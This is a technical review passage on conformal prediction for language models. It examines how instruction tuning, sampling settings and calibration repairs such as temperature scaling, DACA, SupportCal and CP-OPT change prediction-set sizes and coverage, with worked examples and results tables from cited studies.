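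The AUROC of the top answer reveals little about how a distorted score affects the conformal threshold, as three hypothetical models show. Each answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the target coverage is 90%. The number before the slash is the probability of the correct option.

| Model | When it is right | When it is wrong | AUROC of top answer | Lowest probability kept | Average set size |
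|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 / 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 / 0.90, 0.01, 0.01 | 100% | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.97 / 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.90, 0.08, 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.90 / 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.90, 0.01, 0.01 | 50% | 0.08 | 1.2 |

A and B have the same accuracy, the same ECE and a perfect AUROC. But when A is wrong, the right answer is its clear second choice, while B puts it level with the least likely option. The threshold for B therefore has to let in everything. C's top probability is 0.90 on every question and contains no information about whether it is right, yet its sets are as small as A's. (The many ties push coverage to 100% for all three.)

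Real models are not this extreme, and a model that is good at one ranking is probably often good at the other. But the AUROCs that Plaut and colleagues measured don't determine how large the prediction sets will be. Anyone with labelled questions and all the option probabilities can measure f at the threshold, which is no more work than computing an AUROC.

### Easy and hard questions

LAC tends to undercover hard questions, and Dabah and Tirer found that its coverage was similarly uneven across classes on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. LAC's overall coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the 90% target, but in the 5% of classes where it was furthest off, it missed the target by 23 points on average. The corresponding gap for APS was 16 points.

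Polarisation can make this worse, because the probabilities no longer show which questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% accuracy, and half are hard, with 60%. The model is wrong on 25% of all questions, so to reach 90% coverage the sets must include the right answer for 15 of those 25 percentage points, or 60% of the mistakes. If the scores look alike on both kinds of question, the sets cover 60% of the mistakes in each. Coverage is then 96% on easy questions and 84% on hard ones.

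A score could do better if it were higher for the rejected options on easy questions than on hard ones. It could leave each easy question with one option and add all the extra options to the hard questions, covering 75% of the mistakes there. Both kinds of question would then have exactly 90% coverage.

The problem is harder to notice when the model is accurate. If a polarised model is right on 99% of easy questions and 85% of hard ones, it meets a 90% target without including rejected options, so each set contains a single answer. Coverage on the hard questions is 85%, and the user can't tell from the set size which questions are hard.

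Cherian and colleagues found uneven error rates in longer text. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, split each biography into claims, and deleted claims whose confidence was below a conformal threshold. They aimed to leave no more than three false claims in a biography, at a chosen error rate. With one threshold for everybody, the error rate varied with views of the person's Wikipedia page, and the filter was less reliable for people who are probably rare in the training data. Their method lets the threshold depend on features such as page views. It kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones, and its error rate matched the chosen rate for both groups.

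The confidence score in that comparison was based on how often claims recur in repeated responses, so uneven coverage is not limited to scores based on token probabilities. The remedy also requires knowing in advance which features separate easy questions from hard ones.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

The threshold is a quantile of one particular score, which depends on the prompt, the chat template and the model version. In the 19-question example, the base model's threshold keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20. Applied to the chat model, it would keep almost nothing but the top answer, and coverage would fall to roughly the chat model's accuracy. Applying the chat model's cutoff of 0.002 to the base model would keep coverage high, but the prediction sets would include nearly every option and be useless.

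*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* measures how bad this can get when the questions and the model's training stay the same. It tests eight small models, nearly all instruction-tuned, in twelve settings that combine three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. New questions always use 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, which squares the token probabilities and renormalises them. The calibration scores come from the same setting or one of the other eleven. The target coverage is 90%, and the table gives LAC's average coverage over the eight models.

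| Dataset | Same setting | Average of the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a user who calibrated with the wrong settings could expect 90% coverage and get little more than half. This is probably because, on questions the model gets wrong, a low temperature moves the correct answer's probability closer to zero, below a cutoff that was set on softer probabilities.

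Mismatched settings can also raise coverage. On DBPedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 94.6% coverage with mismatched settings, higher than with matched ones. The study found no ordering of the settings that would predict the direction or size of the error.

The study concludes that a change in either precision or temperature is enough to cause problems, but its averages don't quite show this for precision. When it fixes the temperature for new questions, it still averages over calibration scores from all four temperatures, so temperature may be responsible for most of the loss. Temperature alone is a practical problem, since a provider or user can change it with a single setting.

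Pooling calibration questions from all twelve settings still gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. A safer approach is to compute a threshold for every setting that might be used and take the largest. The resulting set always contains the one that the correct threshold would have given, so coverage is at least 90% in each setting, but the sets can be larger than necessary. The guarantee applies only to the settings included. If the template changes or the model is updated, the user has to calibrate again, or at least check coverage on new labelled questions.

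A new subject causes similar failures. Kumar and colleagues calibrated on computer science and got about 83% coverage on business ethics. Polarisation is likely to increase the loss of coverage. If a polarised model is wrong on 8% of the calibration questions, its threshold keeps only the top answer. On a subject where it is wrong on 25% of questions, coverage drops to 75%. A model whose probabilities became flatter on the harder subject would add some options to its sets, because more of them would pass the same threshold.

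## Do prediction sets grow after instruction tuning?

Instruction tuning can enlarge prediction sets by disrupting the model's ranking of the options, or shrink them by making the model more accurate. Which effect is stronger has to be measured, and few researchers have compared a base model's sets with those of its tuned version. The largest comparison, by Ye and colleagues, found that sets grew after tuning in nearly every case, while a smaller one by Ren and colleagues found that they shrank.

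### Nine pairs of models from 2023

Ye and colleagues used five tasks with 10,000 questions each: MMLU exam questions, reading comprehension, common sense (HellaSwag), choosing a reply in a dialogue, and choosing a summary of a news article. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. They used half the questions in each task to set the threshold, at an error rate of 10%, and the other half to test it. Each reported set size is an average over LAC and APS and over three prompt wordings.

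They tested every tuned model twice, first with the base model's prompt and then with that whole prompt, including its worked examples, in the user's turn of the chat template. The table gives the base model's results, averaged over the five tasks, and the direction in which tuning changed them.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Set size, base | Accuracy, tuned, same prompt | Sets, tuned, same prompt | Sets, tuned, chat template |
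|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.5% | 3.09 | Higher | Larger | Larger |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.4% | 2.56 | Higher | Larger | Larger |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.2% | 2.16 | Lower | Larger | Larger |
| Yi 6B | 69.0% | 2.36 | Lower | Larger | Larger |
| Yi 34B | 81.5% | 1.93 | Lower | Larger | Larger |
| DeepSeek 7B | 45.9% | 3.13 | Higher | Larger | Larger |
| DeepSeek 67B | 71.7% | 2.15 | Higher | No increase reported | Larger |
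| Falcon 7B | 24.8% | 3.75 | Higher | Larger | Larger |
| Falcon 40B | 34.5% | 3.48 | Higher | Larger | Larger |

With the same prompt, six of the nine models became more accurate after instruction tuning, but five of those six also produced larger sets. The Falcon results deserve little weight because the 7B base model was guessing. Its sets were already larger than the 3.6 options that a random score over the four real options would keep.

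The chat template made the Llama 2 sets even larger and lowered accuracy at all three model sizes. Reading the probabilities at the wrong token may explain part of this, because "Answer:" was at the end of the user's turn and Llama 2 often doesn't begin its reply with an answer letter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put "Answer:" in the assistant's turn instead and saw no such loss of accuracy.

### A robot that asks for help

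Ren and colleagues designed their robot planner, KnowNo, for instructions that may be ambiguous. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask before it acts.

KnowNo prompts the language model with a description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples, and the model writes four different next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and asks the model which of the five is correct. LAC then turns the probabilities of the five option letters into a prediction set. If the set contains more than one option, a person chooses from it.

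Scoring answer letters avoids the length problem of whole-sentence scores. In simulated tasks with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", whole-sentence scores kept an average of 4.06 of the five options, and the robot always asked for help. With letter probabilities, the average fell to 2.17 options, and the robot asked for help in 79% of cases.

Some tasks have several acceptable next steps. If a person asks for a cola, for example, a Coke and a Pepsi are both fine. For such tasks, calibration uses the acceptable step with the highest probability. Ren and colleagues also wanted 99% confidence that the guarantee would hold for the particular 400 scenarios they had labelled, so they calibrated at a stricter level than the target, roughly 89% for a target of 85%.

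The study compared three models on tasks in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The models included Google's PaLM-2L and an instruction-tuned version of it.

| Model | Correct plans | Average set size | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| PaLM-2L, instruction-tuned | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

The original PaLM-2L planned correctly without help in only 62% of cases. Tuning did not reduce how often the robot asked for help, but it shortened the lists of options the robot presented. Assuming no set was empty, sets with more than one option averaged 2.8 options before tuning and 2.3 after. Ren and colleagues also report far fewer sets of three or four options after tuning.

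GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E and avoided A and B. Its plans still met the target but required human help much more often. This shows that letter bias increases the need for help, but it does not show the effect of tuning, because Ren and colleagues did not test a base version of GPT-3.5. Only the original PaLM-2L controlled the real robot, and nobody carried out the other two models' plans.

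The PaLM-2L result comes from one pair of models on one kind of task. The model also wrote the options it chose from, so the tuned version may have produced clearer alternatives rather than better probabilities. If "instruction-tuned" meant only supervised training on examples, without preference training, the model may also have avoided one likely source of distortion.

### A test of GPT-4o mini

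Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, applied conformal prediction to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a chat model with no public base version, using 200 MMLU questions for calibration and 300 for testing. Yang reports an ECE of about 0.55, far higher than Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured for any chat model, but coverage stayed close to its target. The last column shows how many of the four options a random score would keep at the same coverage.

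| Target | Coverage | Average set size | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.3% | 3.94 | 3.93 |
| 90% | 88.7% | 3.67 | 3.55 |
| 80% | 80.7% | 3.46 | 3.23 |
| 70% | 73.3% | 3.23 | 2.93 |

Yang attributes the large sets to the model's genuine uncertainty about hard questions. That is hard to believe, because the model answered 76.5% of the calibration questions correctly. Sets containing only its first choice should therefore have met the 70% coverage target, yet the sets averaged more than three options.

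The ECE is also impossible if it refers to the top answer, because with an average confidence of 0.804 it could be at most about 0.43. It would reach that maximum if every wrong answer had a confidence of 1 and the right answers averaged 0.744, which gives 0.235 × 1 + 0.765 × 0.256.

Both oddities would appear if the answer key had been misaligned with the probabilities. Accuracy against a scrambled key is about 25%, and 0.804 minus 0.25 is about 0.55, which matches the reported ECE. The sets would also be about as large as those from a random score. This explanation is a guess, but the results should not count as evidence that chat models need very large sets. Coverage still held, with LAC averaging 90.9% over 50 random splits at the 90% target.

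For comparison, *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, and its prediction sets averaged about 2.6 options at 95% target coverage. GPT-4o mini's sets averaged 3.85 at the same target.

Yang also checked for missing probabilities. OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, but these included all four letters on every question, so no probabilities were missing. Some letters were close to being excluded. On 26% of questions, at least one letter had a log-probability below −10 (a probability of less than 0.00005).

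Yang tested the effect of missing letters by replacing a random share of the log-probabilities with very low values. Replacing 10% changed coverage by at most 1.3 percentage points. Replacing 30% to 50% with −100 or less raised coverage to 100%, and every set contained all four options.

Yang describes the replaced values as test data, but the calibration scores must have changed too. With the old threshold, a letter whose value was replaced with zero would have dropped out of its set, and coverage would have fallen. Replacing the right letter's value on 30% of the calibration questions raises the threshold for a 90% target high enough to admit every letter. In practice, missing values would not be random, because the missing letters are the ones the model ranks least likely. They affect the threshold only on questions where one of them is the right answer.

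### Why the results disagree

KnowNo uses LAC alone, while Ye and colleagues average LAC with APS, and the average can reverse a comparison. They give separate results for eleven models, including these two on HellaSwag:

| Model | Accuracy | LAC set size | APS set size | Average | APS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 91.0% | 1.01 | 3.03 | 2.02 | 99.2% |
| Yi 6B | 76.5% | 1.53 | 2.22 | 1.88 | 94.9% |

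Ye and colleagues cite this pair as a case where the more accurate model is also the more uncertain one, but LAC ranks the two models' uncertainty in the opposite order. APS kept about three options for Qwen 14B and exceeded its coverage target by nine points. Their version of APS gives scores close to 1 to correct answers that the model assigns high probability, so the threshold ends up near 1 and the prediction sets include options with almost no probability.

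This problem would especially affect overconfident chat models. If tuning left LAC sets at 2.0 options and enlarged APS sets from 2.6 to 3.2, the average of the two would rise from 2.3 to 2.6. Some of the growth Ye and colleagues found may therefore come from APS, but they report only the average for the chat models.

Another of their experiments suggests that sharper probabilities aren't the whole explanation. They sharpened and flattened InternLM-7B's probabilities with softmax temperatures from 0.2 to 10, and the average set size stayed fairly stable. But InternLM-7B is a weak model, with 49% accuracy, and its LAC and APS sets were similar in size to begin with, so the result might have been different for a model as accurate as Qwen 14B.

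The two answer options that are never right could also cause the growth. Chat models may have learned to say "I don't know" more readily, which would raise that option's probability and bring it into more sets. Removing both options cut the Yi 6B base model's average set size from 2.36 to 1.89. *Knowing When to Abstain* found that adding an option to abstain usually enlarged the sets on medical questions, and had a much larger effect than deleting key details from the question. KnowNo also adds an option, "an option not listed here", but it can be the right answer.

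The prompt also affects set size. When the worked examples were removed from the prompt, Llama 2 70B's average set grew from 2.16 to 2.72 options and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 63.6%. Yi 34B also became less accurate, but its average set shrank slightly, from 1.93 to 1.88. A difference of half an option between a base model and a chat model could come from the prompt alone.

A large prediction set means different things on different tasks. An MMLU question has one right answer, so a perfect model would need only one option. But a person might ask a kitchen robot to put a Coke in "the drawer" when there are two drawers, each equally likely to be the right one. The robot can't learn from training which drawer the person meant. This may be why tuning shrank KnowNo's larger sets without changing how often the robot asked for help.

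Mixing easy and hard questions can also enlarge the sets. When Ye and colleagues used one threshold for all five tasks instead of one per task, the average set grew from 1.93 to 2.18 options for Yi 34B, but only from 3.09 to 3.15 for Llama 2 7B. If tuning improves a model more on some tasks than on others, a shared threshold could hide part of the benefit.

### What a cleaner comparison needs

Newer conformal studies don't settle the question. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang and colleagues tested only tuned models. *TECP* (2025), which scores sampled answers by the entropy of their tokens, covers several models but no matched pairs of base and tuned models. At an error rate of 10%, it kept about nine of ten sampled answers for every model, so any effect of tuning would have been hard to see.

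A better test would give a base model and its tuned version the same questions, fixed options and calibration splits, and leave out options that are always wrong. It would use both a plain prompt and the chat template, begin the assistant's turn with "Answer:", and check that the option letters receive most of the probability. Temperature and numerical precision would need to be the same in calibration and testing. Testing successive versions of one model, like the three Mistral 7B models that Nakkiran and colleagues used, could also show which stage of training changes the prediction sets.

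The results for LAC and APS should appear separately, each with its coverage, because larger sets don't indicate a worse score if they also have higher coverage. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* also found APS more conservative than LAC in many of its tests. Average set size is also not enough when a person has to step in whenever a set contains more than one option. In the Llama 3.1 8B test, 78% of one method's sets contained more than one option, compared with 54% of another's, although the two methods had the same coverage and nearly the same average set size.

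The comparison also needs to control for accuracy. Suppose a base model answers 70% of questions correctly and its tuned version 80%. At 90% coverage, the base model's sets must include the right answer for two thirds of the questions it gets wrong, but the tuned model's sets must do so for only half. The tuned model could then have smaller sets even if it ranked the options below its top choice less accurately. A second comparison, with the base model still at 90% and the tuned model's target raised to 93.3%, would require two thirds from both and show whether tuning had damaged the ranking.

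## Can the logits be repaired instead of replaced?

A conformal threshold works well when right answers rank above wrong ones across all questions. Repairing the logits therefore helps only if it improves that ranking, and ECE can fall without the ranking improving. Repairs range in complexity from adjusting a single number to training a new score on top of the model to produce small prediction sets.

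### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p_T(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2.5, for example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.86 and 0.14. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Researchers usually choose the T that gives the lowest log loss or ECE on a set of labelled questions.

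In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that their RLHF model looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely fixed the problem.

A single temperature was enough, which is a little surprising. In the formula for π*, preference training adds r(y)/β to each answer's log-probability. Dividing by 2.5 reverses this exactly only if r(y)/β is 1.5 times the answer's original log-probability, plus a constant shared by all answers. Tuning would then have exaggerated the existing differences in probability between answers without changing their order. If the reward also reorders the answers, no temperature can restore their original order.

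Two studies of image classifiers measured how temperature scaling affects prediction sets. Dabah and Tirer chose the temperature on 10% of the validation images, set the conformal threshold on another 10%, and repeated this over 100 random splits with a coverage target of 90%. The class gap in the table is how far APS's coverage was from 90%, averaged over the 5% of classes where it was furthest off. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

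| Images and classifier | T | LAC set size | APS set size | APS class gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
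| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

Better calibration made APS's sets larger, by more than 70% in two cases, but it also made coverage more even across classes. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the images got larger sets, about half got sets of the same size, and the rest got slightly smaller ones, so the growth did not come from a few extreme images. LAC's sets hardly changed in size, and the differences in its coverage between classes showed no clear trend.

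*Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* found the same pattern with six calibration methods, including temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, the methods cut a ResNet50's ECE from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%, but the average APS prediction set grew from 4.9 classes to between 6.7 and 12.5.

### Why softer probabilities enlarge APS sets

APS adds up probabilities from the most probable option down to the candidate. Softening moves probability towards the end of the list, so every running total falls except the last, which is always 1. The threshold falls too, because it is one of these totals. The effect on the prediction sets depends on whether the threshold falls further than the totals on a typical new question.

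In this invented example, the first question sets the threshold because its third option is correct, and the second question is new. Applying a temperature of 2 means taking the square root of each probability and renormalising.

| | Probabilities | Running totals | Running totals with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question that sets the threshold | 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.95, 1 | 0.33, 0.62, 0.88, 1 |
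| New question | 0.93, 0.05, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.93, 0.98, 0.995, 1 | 0.70, 0.86, 0.95, 1 |

Before softening, the threshold is 0.95 and the new question's set contains one option. Softening lowers the threshold to 0.88, but it lowers the total at the second option further, from 0.98 to 0.86, so the set now contains two options. Dabah and Tirer explain their results by noting that the threshold tends to come from a hard question with spread-out probabilities, which softening changes less than the peaked probabilities of a typical question.

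Their proof covers only small changes around a given set of probabilities. The other study's theorem shows that an upper limit on average set size falls with the temperature, but not that the sets themselves shrink. The experiments are stronger evidence. When the researchers lowered the temperature of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, from 1.3 to 0.5, its average APS set shrank from about 20 classes to 5.

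The same researchers then built ConfTS, which chooses the temperature to make prediction sets small. It minimises the squared distance between the threshold and the right answer's APS score, since a threshold just above that score includes few wrong answers. On ImageNet at 90% coverage, it chose temperatures between 0.52 and 0.79, making overconfident classifiers even more confident. A ResNet50's average APS set shrank from 9.1 classes to 4.8.

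At temperatures of 0.2 and below, rounding turned some small probabilities into zeros, and the sets grew again. A polarised chat model may already produce probabilities this extreme.

Dabah and Tirer recommend using two temperatures, one for the probabilities a user sees and another for the prediction sets. This is sensible because the two purposes can require opposite changes in temperature.

### What this means for language models

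Neither study tested a chat model. Dabah and Tirer used only image classifiers. The other study included two language models, BERT and GPT-Neo-1.3B, but froze them and trained a linear classifier on top to sort news stories and encyclopaedia entries by topic. ConfTS shrank GPT-Neo's APS sets on the encyclopaedia entries from 3.2 topics to 2.2. The probabilities used to build these sets came from the new classifier, not from GPT-Neo's own next-token logits.

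Both studies also used the randomised version of APS, so sharpening the probabilities may not shrink the sets in the same way with the version that Ye and colleagues used on language models.

With LAC, calibration by temperature scaling increased the average set size of one CIFAR-100 classifier from 2.23 to 2.34 classes and reduced another's from 1.88 to 1.83. Across the range of temperatures tested, LAC's sets were usually smallest near T = 1 and grew at low temperatures.

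Rescaling the logits may still help chat models. The classifiers in the table needed temperatures of at most 1.8, while Kadavath's RLHF model needed 2.5. If tuning had simply multiplied a calibrated model's logits by 2.5, the result would be the same as running that model at a temperature of 0.4. LAC might benefit from undoing such a large change, but there is less room for improvement with four options than with a hundred classes.

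### Scores that use ranks more than values

If the sizes of the probabilities are unreliable, a score can depend more on their order. RAPS (regularised adaptive prediction sets) adds a penalty to the APS score for options far down the list:

s(x, y) = APS score + λ × max(0, rank of y − k)

Here λ and k are numbers the user chooses. The penalty keeps out the long tail of improbable classes that makes APS sets large. In Dabah and Tirer's ImageNet test with ResNet152, RAPS reduced the average set size from 6.34 classes to 2.71. Temperature scaling then increased it to 4.30, so RAPS is still sensitive to the scale of the probabilities.

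SAPS, or sorted adaptive prediction sets, goes further. Huang, Xi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*. It ignores every probability except the largest, p_max:

s(x, y) = u × p_max, if y is the most probable option

s(x, y) = p_max + (rank of y − 2 + u) × λ, otherwise

The random number u, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. With u = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, a question whose options have probabilities of 0.985, 0.010, 0.004 and 0.001 gets scores of 0.49, 1.09, 1.29 and 1.49, while one with 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 gets 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. With a threshold of 1.1, SAPS keeps two options for the confident question and all four for the uncertain one. The result would be the same if the confident question's second option had a probability of one in a million instead of 0.010.

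SAPS could help with a polarised chat model whose tiny probabilities are mostly noise but still rank the options usefully. Suppose a model always gives its first choice a probability of about 1. Its first choice is right on 80% of four-option questions, and its second on another 12%. To reach 90% coverage, SAPS always keeps the first choice and adds the second five times in six, for an average of 1.83 options. LAC with rounded probabilities and random tie-breaking needed 2.5.

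But SAPS relies on p_max to tell easy questions from hard ones. If p_max is nearly the same for every question, chance determines whether each prediction set has one or two options. Scale also affects SAPS. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* reports that retuning the temperature with ConfTS led to small SAPS sets too.

### Using the base model as a guide

Choosing a temperature normally takes labelled questions. DACA, the method introduced in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses unlabelled ones instead. It runs the base and chat models on these questions and chooses the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.

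DACA fits the temperature using only the questions on which the base and chat models choose the same answer. On the others, the base model's probabilities indicate how reliable its own answer is, not the chat model's. Suppose there are two options, and the chat model gives A a probability of 0.95 while the base model gives it 0.40. Raising the temperature can lower the chat model's probability for A only towards 0.50, so the best temperature for that question is infinite. Enough such questions would push the shared temperature too high and make the chat model underconfident.

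The table gives the average ECE over MMLU's 57 subjects. The last column shows ordinary temperature scaling with labels.

| Chat model | Unrepaired | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

DACA did about as well as labelled temperature scaling, but the comparison favours DACA. The researchers chose a separate temperature for each subject using MMLU's small validation sets, so the labelled version had little data.

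The guide can be a base model other than the chat model's own. With Gemma 3 12B's base model as the guide, DACA cut GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, from 21.2% to 7.0%. Outsiders can therefore apply DACA to a closed model if its interface returns token probabilities.

Luo and colleagues also tested three successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B from the research institute Ai2. Without DACA, ECE on MedMCQA was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. DACA reduced all three to 6% or less. The results without DACA add to the evidence on which training stage harms calibration, because here DPO raised ECE sharply and the reinforcement learning after it barely changed it.

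Discarding disagreements wastes a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SupportCal* that, across a broad pool of models, the median chat model disagreed with its base version on 29% of MedMCQA questions and 47% of MathQA's maths word problems. As they put these questions back, ECE fell until roughly half were included, then rose.

SupportCal therefore gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is the base model's probability for the chat model's answer divided by its probability for its own top answer, multiplied by the average of the same ratio in other base models of similar size. A disagreement gets a high weight only if the chat model's answer was almost as probable as the top answer in all of these base models. Across 12 chat models on MedMCQA, SupportCal's average ECE was 5.1%, compared with 6.7% for DACA.

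The same paper gives an exact condition for a finite best temperature. For each question, the relevant quantity is the average of the chat model's logits weighted by the base model's probabilities, minus their plain average. The weighted mean of this quantity over all questions must be positive. The DACA paper stated a simpler rule, that the temperature is infinite for any question where the base model gives the chat model's answer less than an equal share. This rule always holds with two options but can fail with more. For example, suppose the chat model's logits are 3, 2.9, −3 and −3 and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05. The base model gives the chat model's answer 0.2, which is below the equal share of 0.25, but the difference between the two averages is about 2.4, so the best temperature is finite.

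*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also criticises DACA for discarding disagreements. It argues that matching the final confidence is not enough, because post-training also changes the model's intermediate inference steps. Its method is meant to correct both.

DACA and SupportCal each produce a single temperature, so they should affect prediction sets much as ordinary temperature scaling does, with little change for LAC. Not needing labels is less of an advantage here than elsewhere, because conformal prediction requires labelled questions anyway, but it does leave all of those labels available for setting the threshold.

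### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues changed the model itself, fine-tuning four preference-trained models to give the right option letter on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. They used LoRA with log loss and made five passes over the data. The table gives the ECE of the top answer on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources, and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, which the models had not trained on.

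| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuned | ARC, before | ARC, temperature scaling | ARC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

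Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling on familiar kinds of question, and it raised accuracy by one to four points. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did slightly better for two of the four models. Both methods learned from labelled questions in the original three sources, and part of the repair carried over to new sources.

The paper also reports class-wise ECE, which measures calibration across all the answer letters, including the rejected ones, whose probabilities matter for prediction sets. On familiar questions, temperature scaling had a lower class-wise ECE than fine-tuning for every model (0.036 versus 0.080 for OLMo 2). On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning had the lower class-wise ECE for three of the four models. The method that better calibrates a displayed confidence may therefore not be the better one for a conformal score.

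Another version of the method also trained on the text of the questions and added a penalty for calibration error. It raised the Llama model's accuracy on familiar questions from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Xiao and colleagues see this as a trade-off. They define a critical accuracy, the highest a model can reach with perfect calibration, and argue that calibration must worsen above it.

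Such a limit may not matter for ECE. A model whose confidence always equals its accuracy has a top-answer ECE of zero, however accurate it is. The 21-point gain also almost disappeared on ARC-Challenge, where the two fine-tuned versions of the Llama model were both 80% accurate. The extra training may have taught the model something specific to the three sources.

The researchers did not build prediction sets. Unlike temperature scaling, fine-tuning can reorder the options, so it could improve or worsen the ranking that determines set size. Finding out which would require a test on labelled questions.

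### Training a score for small sets

In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) trained a score directly for conformal prediction and left the language model as it was. Their method, CP-OPT, looks for a score g(x, y), higher for better answers, and a cut-off τ that together solve

minimise the average number of options with g(x, y) ≥ τ, subject to coverage ≥ 1 − α

Gradient descent can't solve this directly, because an option is either in the set or out of it, and a tiny change in the score usually changes nothing. CP-OPT therefore replaces the yes-or-no decision with a smooth one, 1/(1 + exp(−β(g(x, y) − τ))). This is close to 1 when the score is well above the cut-off and close to 0 when it is well below, and a larger β makes the step steeper. With smoothed versions of set size and coverage, the training objective is

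average size + λ (coverage − (1 − α))² − average log g(x, right answer) + λ₁ ‖g‖²

The squared term penalises coverage above or below the target, the logarithm rewards high scores for right answers, and the last term keeps the network's weights small.

The score comes from a three-layer neural network. The network takes as input the logits of the option letters and the language model's penultimate-layer activations at the last token of the prompt. Its layers get narrower, and a final softmax gives one number per option.

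Vishwakarma and colleagues tested CP-OPT on three instruction-tuned models with a coverage target of 95%. In ToolAlpaca, a model must choose the right software tool for a task, and they added wrong options to create questions with up to 15 choices. Each cell gives the average set size, first with softmax probabilities and then with CP-OPT.

| Questions | Options | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 9B |
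|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 2.56 → 2.53 | 2.21 → 2.16 | 2.94 → 2.40 |
| MMLU | 15 | 7.69 → 7.18 | 6.64 → 6.52 | 11.71 → 10.04 |
| ToolAlpaca | 15 | 1.97 → 1.67 | 1.68 → 1.54 | 3.54 → 1.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 4 | 3.34 → 2.69 | 2.85 → 2.53 | 2.74 → 1.88 |

The sets were significantly smaller in 23 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and number of options. In six of those 23, coverage also fell significantly, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The most serious case was Llama 3 on four-option TruthfulQA, where coverage dropped from 96.0% to 92.4%.

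On ordinary MMLU questions, the gain was tiny for Llama 3 and Phi-3 but large for Gemma 2. This Gemma model had an extra round of preference training with SimPO. It was more accurate than Llama 3 (67.6% versus 64.0%), yet its probabilities gave larger sets, so they must have ranked its rejected options poorly. CP-OPT reduced its average set size below Llama 3's. Coverage fell by about one point, which probably explains only part of the reduction.

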